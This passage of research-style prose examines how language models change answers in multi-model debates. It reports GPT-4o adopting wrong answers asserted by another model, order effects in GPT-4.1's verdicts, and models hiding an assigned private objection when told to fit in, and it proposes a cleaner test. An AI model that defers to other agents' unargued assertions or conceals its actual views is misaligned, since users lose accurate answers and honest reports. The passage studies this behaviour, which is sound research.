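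But text can sway a model without being a good argument. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a wrong answer from another model on questions where it had already seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 65% of the time when the other model only asserted it, and 78% when the answer came with generic text that did nothing to solve the problem. The generic text had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lowering its rate from 24% to 12%. Plausible but wrong reasoning misled both models more often than the generic text did.

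The order effects in the AITA debates are harder to justify. In parallel debates, GPT-4.1 and Claude initially disagreed on 33.9% of posts, and GPT-4.1 then revised its verdict on 3.1% of posts, or about one disagreement in eleven. When GPT-4.1 read Claude's case before giving its own verdict, first-round disagreement fell to about 10%, so reading the case first seems to have removed about 70% of the disagreements. Claude's arguments were presumably about as good in both formats, so GPT-4.1 must have given them too much weight in one or too little in the other.

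Instructions can also produce agreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the prompt gave most of the models a private objection to a policy and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". GPT-4o mini conformed 55% to 65% of the time, whether the group had 10 members or 40. This shows that a model will hide an assigned opinion when asked to fit in, which is different from being persuaded.

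The reflection control shows that the other models' messages caused the additional agreement, not the extra time to think, but it doesn't show which of the two readings is right on a moral question. On factual questions, researchers can also check whether the changes were improvements. Of the 960 changes that Hao and colleagues attributed to seeing other copies' answers, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Nobody can sort changes of mind about the car ban this way, and Batra and colleagues warn that a change of stance doesn't establish harmful conformity.

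A better test would keep the other model's verdict fixed and vary its argument. A judge that opposes the car ban could read a verdict in favour of it, supported either by a strong argument or by an equally long text that makes no real case. People on both sides of the issue would first rate the two texts, and a judge that supports the ban would get the same test in reverse. If the judge switches equally often for both texts, it is following the verdict. If it switches mainly for the strong argument, whether it reads that argument before or after giving its own verdict, the switch looks much more reasonable.
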